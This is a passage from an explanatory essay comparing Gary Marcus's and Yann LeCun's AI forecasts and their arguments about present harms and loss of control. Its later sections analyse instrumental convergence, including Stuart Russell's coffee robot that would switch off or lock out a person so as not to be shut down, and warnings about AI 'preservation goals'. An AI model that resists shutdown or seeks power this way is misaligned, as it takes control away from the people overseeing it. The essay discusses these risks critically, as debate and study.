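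A panel of judges will decide, so any count in December 2026 is only an estimate. Translating proofs looks closest to done. The judges would test the AI on 20 papers that rest on mathematics already in computer-checkable libraries, and it would have to translate all 20 correctly. The two men agreed to these easier terms after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the task. Litt has since lost a different bet, about whether AI could write a paper good enough for a prestigious journal, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*.

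The novel is probably within reach too. The film is less certain, because today's best models make most of their simple mistakes when interpreting images. Biographies and legal briefs both depend on not making things up, but the briefs should be easier because a program can check whether a cited case exists. Whether AI passes the code and video game tasks depends on how strictly the judges interpret "reliably" and "almost any".

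Even if AI did all seven of those tasks, Brundage would lose unless AI also wrote the book or the screenplay, or made the discovery. The best candidate is a proof OpenAI published in September 2026 that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. The judges would have to decide whether a theorem counts as a scientific discovery and how much human work went into it. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen.

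In Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, users of the forecasting site at one point gave Marcus an 83% chance of beating Brundage. Yet they put the chance that AI would complete more than two of the tasks in the bet he had offered Musk before 2030 at 96%, which would lose him that bet. Ordinary adults can do most of the Musk tasks, but very few people can do those in the Brundage bet. Marcus can therefore win the Brundage bet even if language models turn out to be much better than he expected in 2022.

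### LeCun's "never"

LeCun seldom attaches a date to a forecast. His best-known forecast comes from a January 2022 conversation with Lex Fridman. If you put an object on a table and push the table, he said, the object obviously moves too. He believed no text explains this, so no language model, not even a "GPT-5000", would ever learn it. A year later GPT-4 handled such questions easily, as the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner pointed out in *Situational Awareness* in 2024.

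By then people had transcribed and discussed the interview, so the example existed in text, and a correct answer to that exact question proves little. But the models can also answer new questions of the same kind, so text evidently contains more about how objects behave than LeCun thought.

He now puts the point more cautiously. *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (Nam, 2026) reports that he said at an event in Seoul in October 2026 that language models do not *reliably* understand physical laws or predict what an action will lead to. This claim is much easier to defend because it describes current models, while the remark about GPT-5000 covered every text-trained model anyone would ever build.

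LeCun's comparisons with animals and children are harder to judge. In May 2024 he wrote on X that before working out how to control AI much smarter than people, researchers needed some hint of a design for a system "smarter than a house cat". Language models can already do things no cat can, such as prove theorems, so the comparison means little until someone specifies which of the cat's abilities count. LeCun means its grasp of the physical world and its ability to plan movements.

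In 2024 LeCun asked why AI that could pass the bar exam could not learn to clear a dinner table and fill the dishwasher, which a ten-year-old can learn in one go. Two years later, in Seoul, he said robots would need a completely new kind of AI before they could do things they had not been trained to do. Marcus's kitchen task tests much the same ability, so the two men will either both be right or both be wrong on this forecast.

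In January 2025, TechCrunch reported that LeCun had said in Davos that within five years nobody "in their right mind" would use language models as the central component of an AI system. Almost two years later, language models still fill that role in the strongest public systems, and his deadline is about three years away.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The strongest evidence against both men's doubts comes from mathematics. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which are rules that use polynomials to turn each point into another point. If a quantity called the Jacobian determinant has the same nonzero value everywhere, you can undo the map within a small neighborhood of any point. The conjecture was that you can then undo the map as a whole.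 As Fortune (2026) explains, the new map has a determinant of −2 everywhere but sends three different starting points to the same destination, so it cannot be undone. Anyone can check this with algebra.

On October 6 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on more than 370 problems. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) reasonably complained that OpenAI had revealed almost nothing about its method or its failure rate. He wrote that the system might be "a legitimate step toward AGI", or it might be a clever use of proof-checking software that would not work in any other field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz provided some of the missing information in *New Math from OpenAI*. He reported that the model had received about 4,000 problems,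 mostly with a single prompt, which means it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven.

Then, on November 20, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof, which he had found with Claude, was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. It came without a readable paper. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, describes how Lean's users confirmed that the code proved the standard statement of the hypothesis and not an easier one, and ran it through several independently written checkers in case Lean itself had a bug. They certified the proof the next day. A week before the announcement, forecasters had expected a solution around 2035, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

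Marcus's theory is that networks do well near their training data and fail far from it. Nobody had written down a proof of the Riemann hypothesis before, so Claude can't have copied one. The proof does draw on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, and a defender of the theory could say that Claude assembled it from known pieces. But human mathematicians also build on earlier work. If combining old results into a new proof of this difficulty counts as staying near the data, the theory now rules out little that people would want from a machine.

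### Marcus's answer

Marcus replied two days after the announcement, calling the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but explaining why it had not changed his mind. *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026) makes three main points: a gifted human guided the work, the work depended on Lean and a huge library of formal mathematics, and the result resembles the 1997 victory of IBM's computer Deep Blue over the chess champion Garry Kasparov, which led to little outside chess.

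Alpöge's account partly supports the point about guidance. He says he was combining two ideas in a simplified setting and led Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." So Alpöge chose the approach, and Claude did much of the hardest work. Marcus thinks current AI could not have done it alone. Nobody knows whether he is right, because nobody has tried to repeat the work without Alpöge. But a model that makes progress on hundreds of problems, mostly from single prompts, does not always need human guidance.

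Marcus has a stronger case about Lean. When a model makes a mistake in a formal proof, Lean rejects the step and the model can try again. This is how a 17-million-line argument can stay valid, although LeCun's formula for compounding errors would give it no chance if nothing caught the mistakes. Medicine and business have no equivalent of Lean, and Marcus can fairly say that he expected mathematics to benefit most.

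He also calls Lean a symbolic AI system, which makes the proof a success for the hybrids he has always recommended. But Lean mainly checks proofs. The ideas came from Alpöge and from Claude, a neural network. Marcus had thought neural networks were bad at long chains of abstract reasoning. This division of labor is nearly the reverse of the one he proposed for the frogs, where the network would read the story and the symbolic program would do the reasoning.

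The comparison with Deep Blue is the weakest of the three. It holds for economic value, since a proof about prime numbers will not help a company negotiate a contract. But Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude is a general-purpose language model that also writes programs and answers letters.

Marcus added that the proof was inelegant, at 250,000 pages, and that as far as he had heard, it contained no new techniques or concepts. Alpöge had described new ideas in a statement two days earlier. On November 25 a 76,000-line version appeared, more than 200 times shorter than the original, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed it with computer checks.

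Marcus's best point can also support a conclusion he would not welcome. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that AI could wipe out humanity, agrees that the method should work for anything people can test definitively. He thinks this includes improving AI.

### LeCun's answer

LeCun had made his concession before the Riemann proof. In Seoul on October 12, he said that current AI only replays accumulated human knowledge, except in mathematics and software development (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*).

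LeCun was right to make exceptions for the two fields in which a computer can check a model's answers during training, but those exceptions are hard to reconcile with his larger argument. If predicting one token after another could only reproduce old knowledge, it would not produce new theorems. The limit in other fields must then come at least partly from a shortage of good feedback, which engineers may be able to fix without abandoning language models. LeCun could answer that the physical world is different because text describes it so poorly, and the results in mathematics don't bear on that argument.

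### Where the models still fail

In fields without a proof checker, recent measurements support the doubters much more. Google researchers led by Kelly published *Humanity's First Exam* on November 24, 2026. It has 544 questions that people find easy, built from questions that some model had already gotten wrong. On a single try, the five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly. When the researchers required a model to be right every time, over repeated tries and slightly changed versions of a question, the average for those five fell to 86%. They argue that ordinary benchmarks measure the best a model can do and hide how poorly it sometimes performs.

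A small chance of error on each try can produce such a drop. A model with a 97% chance of being right on each try would get five independent tries all right only 86% of the time. Because the researchers started from known failures, the test probably overstates how often models fail on everyday questions. Its finding about vision is harder to dismiss. Visual mistakes accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped far less with pictures than with text. LeCun's theory would predict this weakness.

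Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often they guess when they don't know a fact. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model fails to answer correctly on which it gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know. If a model knows the answers to 60 questions out of 100 and has a hallucination rate of 50%, it gives 20 wrong answers and declines to answer the other 20. The firm's results from October and November 2026 differ enormously from model to model:

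| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

Marcus is right that some of the best models still make things up. But all four are built on language models, so the design does not force a model to guess half the time. A low hallucination rate doesn't show that a model has much knowledge, since one that declined every question would score zero. But a system that declines when it lacks the answer is much safer to use for an obituary. Marcus explains hallucination by saying that the model has no record of the facts, which does not explain how some models do this so much better than others.

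In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published on November 17, the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. On no task did any model meet the standard that Epoch expects of its employees, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks.

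In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans. This looks much like what LeCun described in Seoul. The study was small, covered one organization's work and set a high bar by comparing the models with professional researchers. But it shows that benchmark scores are a poor guide to whether someone can trust a model to do a job.

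### Has scaling fixed it?

Results like these go out of date quickly. As Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet* argued in 2022, bigger models tend to fix the flaws that Marcus finds in smaller ones. The examples of the pushed table and the frogs both fit this pattern.

In a comment on Astral Codex Ten, someone who appears to be Marcus replied that his main claim in 2022 was about scaling up training data alone. On that narrow reading, he has not been proven wrong. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, lists four things that have driven progress: the initial training on huge amounts of data, reinforcement learning, more computing time for each answer, and the software that turns models into agents. Marcus's claim concerned only the first, and because companies pursued all four together, nobody knows how much progress more data alone would have brought.

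But many readers took "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" to mean that progress would slow down, and it did not. Many others also underestimated AI. Todd found that over 18 months, superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting world events) and the general public did so the most, and that AI experts were also too cautious.

The claim that language models are a dead end has held up worst in mathematics, where the models now produce results that experts had thought were years away. It has held up better in seeing and acting in the physical world, which LeCun always emphasized. He is trying to build the alternative at AMI Labs, which is developing world models based on JEPA for industry. The company could make his case by showing a robot that learns an unfamiliar household job in a few tries while robots run by language models keep failing at it. LeCun's own deadline is January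 2030, just after the one Marcus offered Musk.

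## Marcus's argument: unreliable systems are dangerous now

Marcus thinks language models are dangerous in large part because they are unreliable. People believe the models because they write well, and nobody can tell in advance when they will be wrong. They are also cheap enough for criminals and propagandists to use on a huge scale. None of this requires a machine smarter than people. The argument is strong on accidents but has held up less well on election misinformation, a harm Marcus predicted with great confidence.

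### From errors to harm

Marcus built up the argument over several essays. It has five steps:

1. Language models write fluently, so people tend to trust them.
2. They are often wrong, in ways that are hard to predict.
3. They cost little to run, enormous numbers of people use them, and companies connect them to other software.
4. People with bad intentions can use them even though they make mistakes.
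5. AI can therefore do serious harm without superhuman intelligence.

In *AI's Jurassic Park moment*, written just after ChatGPT came out, Marcus gives an example that covers the first two. If a user asks why crushed porcelain is good in breast milk, a model may answer that it helps to balance the milk's nutritional content. The answer reads like a leaflet at the doctor's, and a reader couldn't tell from its style that it is false.

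Marcus gave the US Senate more examples in May 2023. A chatbot had falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment, citing a newspaper article that did not exist. Another had told someone posing as a 13-year-old girl how to lie to her parents about a trip with a 31-year-old man. The second chatbot made no factual error, so he evidently also considers a system unreliable if its makers can't count on it to behave as they intended.

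Marcus makes the third step of the argument in his March 2023 essay *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*. His near-term worry is "mediocre AI", which is unreliable but widely deployed. He argues that how much harm a system can do depends more on its power than on its intelligence, and that power often depends on access. His example is that a single idiot with the nuclear codes could destroy the world. He also points to Adept, a startup that had just raised $350 million to let language models operate practically any software.

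Errors that would ruin a medical service need not bother a propagandist. Marcus cites a 2016 RAND report on Russia's "firehose of propaganda", a method that relies on volume and tries to leave people unsure what to believe. Contradictory stories serve that purpose, so he calls hallucination "a virtue" for such users. Language models also make propaganda cheaper. By his figures, Russian troll farms spent more than $1 million a month during the 2016 election, while by late 2022 anyone could buy a custom-trained language model outright for less than $500,000.

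This fourth step changes the argument. Unlike accidents, which happen when a model fails, fraud does harm when the model works, because a phishing email succeeds by being well written. If engineers eliminated hallucination, patients would be safer but fraudsters would be unaffected. Marcus therefore has two arguments, one from unreliability and one from misuse. Only the first depends on his doubts about what AI can do, and the second gets stronger as the models improve.

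In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, Marcus (2026) writes that the trouble with present machines is that they are "too unreliable", not "too smart", and that people are rapidly giving them too much power. He contrasts them with search engines and route planners, which he says are deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output, and have never unexpectedly hacked a website.

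But determinism doesn't make a program correct. The small networks in his early experiments were deterministic once trained, and they still got odd numbers wrong. The advantage of a deterministic program is that engineers can reproduce and trace an error once they find it. This helps in a hospital or a power station, but it is not enough to make a program trustworthy.

### How a better model can do more harm

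An obvious reply is that the models keep getting more accurate. Marcus (2026), in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, grants that there is an argument for this, though he doubts that they will improve fast enough to justify the money invested. His worry about harm could survive a large improvement, because the total depends on more than accuracy:

harm = number of uses × error rate × average damage per error

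Suppose a medical chatbot handles one million consultations and gets 10% of them wrong. Its successor gets only 1% wrong, so many more people use it. They also check its answers less often, because it is usually right. All the figures in this table are invented:

| | Older model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Consultations | 1 million | 100 million |
| Error rate | 10% | 1% |
| Errors | 100,000 | 1 million |
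| Share of errors that users catch | 50% | 10% |
| Errors that nobody catches | 50,000 | 900,000 |

Any one patient is a tenth as likely to get a wrong answer from the better model, but ten times as many patients get a wrong answer. The number of errors that nobody catches rises eighteenfold.

Damage per error can matter more than either of the other factors. A wrong nationality in an actor's biography does almost no harm, but one bad command from a program that controls a power station could kill people. If rare errors do most of the damage, the average error rate is a poor measure of the danger.

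The formula is seriously limited because it leaves out what people would have done otherwise. Suppose the 100 million patients would have asked a relative or searched the web, and been misled 5% of the time. They would have received five million wrong answers, so the chatbot's one million is a large improvement. The arithmetic shows that a more accurate model can cause more harm in total, but not that AI does more harm than good.

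Marcus leans toward that stronger conclusion. In October 2026 he wrote that it was not hard to argue that generative AI had been "a net detriment to society". As for benefits, he cited the economist Torsten Slok, who had found that many of the promised ones were not appearing, and mentioned friends who had gotten a lot out of the technology, mainly for coding. His impression is reasonable, but he did not try to calculate the net effect.

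### Three days of Galactica

Marcus and LeCun had already argued about a real case, Galactica, the language model for scientists that Meta released on November 15, 2022. According to VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica, the doomed model* (2023), Galactica's training data included 48 million scientific papers, and Meta advertised that the model could summarize research, solve math problems and write encyclopedia articles. LeCun promised on Twitter that it would "generate a paper with relevant references, formulas, and everything".

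Galactica was good at textbook knowledge. The Conversation's *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* notes that it could recite E = mc² and predict what sulfuric acid does to salt, but that its explanations were often subtly wrong. It also invented papers, attributing some to real scientists, and users soon got it to write about the history of bears in space.

Other results were nastier. In *Meta takes new AI system offline because Twitter users mean*, Greene (2022) describes getting the system to write research papers on the benefits of eating crushed glass, which it recommended as a source of "dietary silicon". Greene points out that people do need silicon in their diet, which makes the lethal advice more convincing. VICE's *Facebook Pulls Its New AI for Science Because It's Broken and Terrible* reports that the queries "racism" and "AIDS" returned nothing.

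In *A Few Words About Bullshit*, Marcus called the output "pitch perfect and utterly bogus". He expected high school students to love it and thought everyone else should be terrified. In a tweet quoted in The Express Tribune's *Facebook takes down AI that created fake academic papers*, he compared such models to bulls in a china shop, "powerful but reckless", and predicted that they would greatly worsen misinformation.

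Meta took the demo down on November 17, though researchers could still get the model. "It's no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it," LeCun tweeted. "Happy?" He also endorsed a tweet that blamed Marcus and people like him for the loss. In the blog post *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can't handle criticism* (2022), the statistician Andrew Gelman argued that this was absurd, since Meta had made the decision.

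LeCun replied in the comments under Gelman's post that Galactica was a research project, not a product, and that people should think of it as a very good predictive keyboard. He said the team that built it had been so distraught by the reaction that they withdrew the demo themselves. He thought the critics had greatly overestimated the risk and undervalued the benefits. He likened condemning the model because someone had asked it to praise crushed glass to banning kitchen knives because people can stab each other with them. According to The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022), he also compared Galactica to a driving assistant in a car on Twitter.

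Some of his colleagues were more self-critical. Joelle Pineau, then Meta's vice president for AI research, told VentureBeat that the company had withdrawn the demo to avoid misleading people into using it. She said that Galactica hallucinated less than other models, but that people had expected a finished product and Meta should have managed the release better. Ross Taylor, who worked on the model, said in a statement that Willison (2023) reproduces that an overstretched team of eight had put out a demo "without checks" and should have known better.

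The kitchen knife is a fair comparison for what Greene did, because Greene asked for harmful nonsense and got it. It is a poor comparison for the invented references, because a cook can see that a knife is sharp, but a student who asks for sources can't tell that one is fake without looking it up. The driving assistant is a closer comparison, and it supports Marcus's argument more than LeCun's, because the better such a system works, the more tempted the driver is to stop watching the road.

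Galactica was online too briefly to show whether such a model would do much damage. ChatGPT, which had the same weakness, became the test instead when it reached an estimated 100 million monthly users in two months. In February 2023 someone asked LeCun why researchers had to fill in a form to get Llama, Meta's next language model. He replied that people had said the last one would "destroy the fabric of society". Marcus had said something close to that in December 2022, when he called such systems "a real and imminent threat to the fabric of society".

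### Did the flood of misinformation come?

In the same essay, Marcus wrote that society was almost certain to be "overrun by a tidal wave of misinformation". The 2024 elections were the first big test of that prediction. Six weeks before the US vote, more than half of Americans were very or extremely worried that AI would be used to mislead the public, according to Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections*.

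Several groups then counted what had happened:

- In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in that year's elections. Half were not meant to deceive anyone.
- The Alan Turing Institute found only 27 AI-generated items that went viral during European elections, as VICE's *Did AI Deepfakes Change the 2024 US Election?* (2024) reports. Most had reached people who already agreed with them.
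- The News Literacy Project collected about 1,000 examples of misinformation about the American presidential election. Generative AI played a part in about 6% of them, a figure given in Gizmodo's *Deepfakes Barely Impacted 2024 Elections Because They Aren't Very Good, Research Finds* (2024).

*Not the AI election*, by the fact-checkers at PolitiFact, also concludes that the expected avalanche "never materialized" and that older kinds of deception dominated.

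Marcus was right that false material would become cheap to produce. But his prediction also depended on cheaper lies reaching and persuading more people, which is doubtful. Lies were already plentiful before ChatGPT, readers have limited attention, and most people who want a flattering story about their own side can find one without AI. In *Don't Panic Yet* (2025), Felix Simon and Sacha Altay warn that alarm about AI and elections could itself reduce people's trust in democracy, one of the harms Marcus fears from misinformation.

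The counts are inconclusive, however. Brookings agrees that the worst predictions failed but thinks there is too little data to conclude that AI made no difference. A catalog of fakes includes only those that somebody noticed. Marcus had warned mostly about text, and a false paragraph written by a machine is much harder to identify than a doctored video. If the goal is to confuse people, as described in the RAND report, counting those who believed a particular story also misses part of the effect.

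Later research suggests that deepfakes were the wrong thing to watch for. Contrary to what journalists and fact-checkers had expected, *Generative Propaganda* (2025) finds that influencers and political consultants mostly make their use of AI obvious, or use it to promote their own side, because hidden attacks carry legal risks and could damage their reputations. It also finds hostile uses of AI that don't rely on deceptive images.

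By April 2026, AI material was common in American politics. The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026) reported that most state laws on the subject required campaigns to disclose their use of AI but did not limit it.

The volume of fakes that many had feared may have arrived, about two years later than they expected. But more fakes don't necessarily change more votes. Even if the price of producing disinformation falls to zero, as Marcus predicted, a campaign still has to get people to watch its videos.

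Marcus has not withdrawn the prediction. In *Generative AI as Shakespearean tragedy*, he says the problems he warned about in 2022 are "all happening now" and complains that LeCun was often the loudest of those who dismissed them. His October 2026 list of harms still includes "wholesale disinformation", though he gives no figures for it. The supply of false material has probably grown, as he expected, but the evidence so far does not show a tidal wave that overran society.

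### What the other harms have in common

Marcus has always worried about more than misinformation. His book *Taming Silicon Valley* (2024) lists twelve immediate threats from generative AI, including defamation, market manipulation, fake pornography and overreliance on unreliable systems. The October 2026 list adds "cognitive surrender", in which people let the machine do their thinking, and the influence governments can exert through what language models tell users.

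Very few of the harms on the newer list come from a model making a mistake. In fake pornography, phishing and surveillance, the AI does what its user wants. Artists whose work companies took for training would have the same complaint even if the models never hallucinated. Cognitive surrender fits the argument from unreliability best, because blindly trusting a machine does the most harm when the machine is often wrong.

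The hacking is the hardest to reconcile with Marcus's claim that the machines are not too smart. In October 2026 he described a "deluge of hacks" and agreed with a warning by Jason Clinton of Anthropic that things would get a lot worse before they got better. Clinton thought security teams would have to hold on for about 18 months. To the extent that AI is behind the hacks, the danger comes from what it can do. AI agents that act in ways their makers did not intend, as OpenAI's did in July, fit his argument much better.

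So Marcus's case for present danger does not depend on his theory of what language models lack. Someone who thought he was wrong about symbols, and even about hallucination, could still accept most of the October list. The harms are still real, and he can consistently fear both unreliable AI and criminals who use AI competently.

### Catastrophe without extinction

Marcus has always treated human extinction as a separate question, and his answer has changed several times. In March 2023 he posed a thought experiment on Twitter that involved a 1% risk. He explained in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* that the number was not an estimate and that nobody knew the true probability, though it was "not 0%". He also signed an open letter calling for a pause in developing the most powerful AI.

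Two months later, hundreds of scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Marcus did not sign it, as CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023) notes. In an interview quoted in the Taipei Times (2023), he said he was not that concerned about extinction "at least for now, because the scenarios are not that concrete." He worried more about building systems that people could not control very well.

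By May 2025 he considered human extinction extremely unlikely. He reasoned that people are genetically diverse, live all over the planet and are very resourceful, so some would survive even a terrible attack. He also thought AI was unlikely to develop malice any time soon.

That July, in *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*, Marcus raised his p(doom), slang for the probability that AI will destroy humanity, to "maybe 3%". He did so because of Elon Musk, whose company xAI had just released Grok 4, which it could not stop from producing antisemitic abuse. Musk had said that AI would most likely be good for humanity, but that if it wasn't, he would at least like to be alive to see it happen. He also hoped to build tens of billions of robots. Marcus imagined a reckless person with that much power spreading a badly controlled AI through a worldwide fleet of robots, and he did not think the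 AI would have to be very smart.

The change fits the rest of his thinking, because it came from his view of who controls AI and how carefully they do so. He still rated the chance of a billion Musk robots within the decade as near zero. In September 2026 Marcus summed up his position as "my p(doom) is low; my p(dystopia) is high". By catastrophe he means such things as an AI-designed pathogen, a war that starts over AI-generated disinformation, or a hack that destroys critical infrastructure, any of which could kill millions without ending humanity.

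His estimate is low only compared with those of more frightened people in the field. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, had just put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years at more than 10%. Even a 3% chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of 240 million lives, and most governments would treat an asteroid that posed the same risk as an emergency.

Marcus's doubts about what AI can do also make him less worried about extinction. One reason he gave in 2025 for not putting the risk above 3% was that Grok was a long way from human-level intelligence and "hardly smart enough to map out an effective world domination". Because people are scattered and resourceful, some would probably survive a clumsy enemy, but this argument is much weaker if the enemy can plan better than they can. If Marcus has underestimated how fast AI is improving, as the results in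 mathematics suggest, he has less reason to keep his estimate low.

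## LeCun's argument: fears of losing control are unfounded

Marcus thinks AI is unlikely to wipe out humanity. LeCun doesn't worry about it at all, although he expects machines to become smarter than people. The fear he rejects is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and nobody can stop them. Over the years he has given five reasons, often several at once. They are separate claims, and most of them don't depend on his doubts about language models:

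| LeCun's claim | Does it depend on doubting what AI can do? | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can design safety for human-level AI before it exists | Yes | Other technologies became safe through accidents that people survived |
| Intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate | No | Almost any goal gives a machine a reason to seek power |
| Engineers will build guardrails into the machine's objectives | No | Objectives are hard to specify, and trained ones may not hold in new situations |
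| Progress will be gradual, so people will see faults and fix them | Partly | Warnings may come late, and companies may not stop |
| Defenders will have AI at least as good as the attackers' | No | Better AI does not guarantee that every attack fails |

### The turbojet of 1930

At a press event in Paris in June 2023, LeCun called the idea that AI gravely threatens humanity "preposterously ridiculous". He compared asking how to make human-level AI safe to asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). Nobody had invented the turbojet by then, he said, but it later became extremely reliable. He thought people were anxious because they struggled to imagine how a technology that did not exist yet could be safe.

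This argument rests on capability skepticism, since people can put off worrying only for as long as human-level AI is far off. LeCun still thinks it is. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), he says that today's tools are "still not very good at reasoning" and won't lead to human-level AI "for quite a while". That spring, according to Brown University, he also called the industry's bet that language models will get there "complete BS". But he has underestimated language models before, and their results in mathematics make his timetable less reassuring than it was in 2023.

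The history of jet aircraft is also less comforting than LeCun suggests. He mentioned in 2019 that early jetliners lost wings. Engineers could study the wreckage and improve the designs because a crash kills hundreds of people at most. People who fear losing control of AI worry about an accident that might leave nobody alive to learn from it. The comparison therefore reassures only someone who already believes that early AI accidents will be small.

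Engineers can also ask how a machine could fail before they have a working version. Frank Whittle, a British engineer, applied for a turbojet patent in January 1930, seven years before his first engine ran. LeCun similarly published a design in 2022 and now runs a company that is developing it. Yet in 2023 he wrote that until somebody had a "semi credible design", people were discussing "the sex of angels", a French expression for pointless debate. An outline detailed enough to support claims that its guardrails will work is also detailed enough for others to look for ways they could fail.

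박 reports that LeCun went further in Seoul in October 2026, saying that developing AI is safer than building jets, given proper safety standards. This is hard to reconcile with the original comparison, because nobody can know that human-level AI will be safer than a jet if it isn't yet possible to know how to make it safe.

### Would an intelligent machine want power?

LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued in *Scientific American* in 2019 that people overestimate the threat of an accidental AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. Intelligence does not create that drive, they wrote, "any more than horns do". In Paris, LeCun called the fear of a takeover "a projection of human nature on machines". In an interview, he compared working with smarter-than-human assistants to having super-smart colleagues, according to TechRadar's summary, *AI is not the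 problem but regulation might be a big one*.

LeCun's argument doesn't depend on AI staying weak. The best-known objection to it is *instrumental convergence*, the claim that a capable machine with no desire for power itself would still have a reason to seek it and to avoid being switched off, because both help it reach almost any goal.

LeCun debated this on Facebook in 2019 with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, and with his fellow Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange. Russell described a robot that gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off before it gets the coffee, and the robot has a button that switches off the person.

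If fetching the coffee earns a reward of 1 and the person would switch the robot off with probability p, the robot's expected reward is 1 − p if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it presses the button. Pressing the button is the better choice however small p is, and the robot needs no hatred or survival instinct to choose it.

LeCun replied that he understood the argument but thought it mattered only in a fantasy world where people smart enough to build a superintelligent machine were stupid enough to give it "moronic objectives with no safeguards". He compared the argument to warning that cars without brakes would kill people. He said engineers would simply add a penalty for harming anyone to the machine's objective.

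Suppose p is 1% and the penalty for harming a person is 10. The robot also has a third option, which is to lock the person out of the room:

| What the robot does | Expected reward for coffee | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the person | 0.99 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Switches off the person | 1 | 10 | −9 |
| Locks the person out | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The safeguard prevents the killing, but the robot locks the door instead, because nobody thought to penalize that. Zador made a similar suggestion in the debate, though he didn't mean it as a criticism. He said an all-powerful robot could put a force field around its off switch instead of killing everybody. Russell answered that he also wants to avoid a robot nobody can switch off.

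LeCun also said that the robot's interest in surviving ends once it has delivered the coffee. That doesn't hold for open-ended goals. Another participant, Elliot Olds, gave the example of a machine told to make as much money as possible on the stock market, a task that is never finished. LeCun also argued that goals adopted as a means to an end drive behavior much less strongly than built-in ones. If they didn't, he suggested, solitary animals such as orangutans would try to dominate. But orangutans can't work out a long plan for controlling the forest's fruit supply, and the worry is about machines that could make such plans.

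Zador's best point was that a robot is unlikely to choose to kill people, which is risky if it isn't all-powerful because they may fight back. He compared Russell's solution to answering "find two numbers that add up to 4" with 642 and −638, which is correct but not a natural choice. The researcher Alex Turner later complained on the personal website turntrout that nobody in the debate had realized they should be arguing about the *probability* that seeking power is the best strategy for a machine, or that a machine learns to seek it.

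A calculation shows why that probability could be high. Suppose a machine can end up in any of 100 final states, and being switched off is one of them. If its objective is equally likely to favor any of the 100, staying on is better in 99 cases. But engineers don't pick objectives at random, and a trained machine may fall well short of the best strategy. Russell showed that a harmless goal can lead to dangerous behavior, but how often it would do so depends on the objectives that engineers manage to give their machines.

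### Bengio changes sides

Bengio tried to mediate in 2019. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% probability of solving the problem, while Russell was unwilling to risk humanity's existence on those odds. A 0.1% chance of failure is small for most engineering projects, but with eight billion lives at stake, the expected loss is eight million lives. Bengio thought at the time that machines that could pose this risk were not coming soon, and he agreed with LeCun that the real questions were different from the "terminator scenarios" in the media.

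On June 22, 2023, Bengio and Max Tegmark debated LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell at Roy Thomson Hall in Toronto. Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* gives the motion as "AI research and development poses an existential threat", which Bengio and Tegmark supported. Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it, according to *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*. The vote afterwards moved a few points toward LeCun and Mitchell, but a clear majority still supported the motion.

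The small shift suggests that LeCun's side argued somewhat more persuasively that evening. It is weak evidence of the size of the risk, because people who put the chance of extinction at 1% and people who put it at 90% could both have voted yes.

Bengio has since become more worried. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*, reports Bengio's warning that machines with their own "preservation goals" could threaten humanity's survival within ten years. Self-preservation was also the subject of LeCun and Russell's earlier argument on Facebook.

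### Guardrails in the objective

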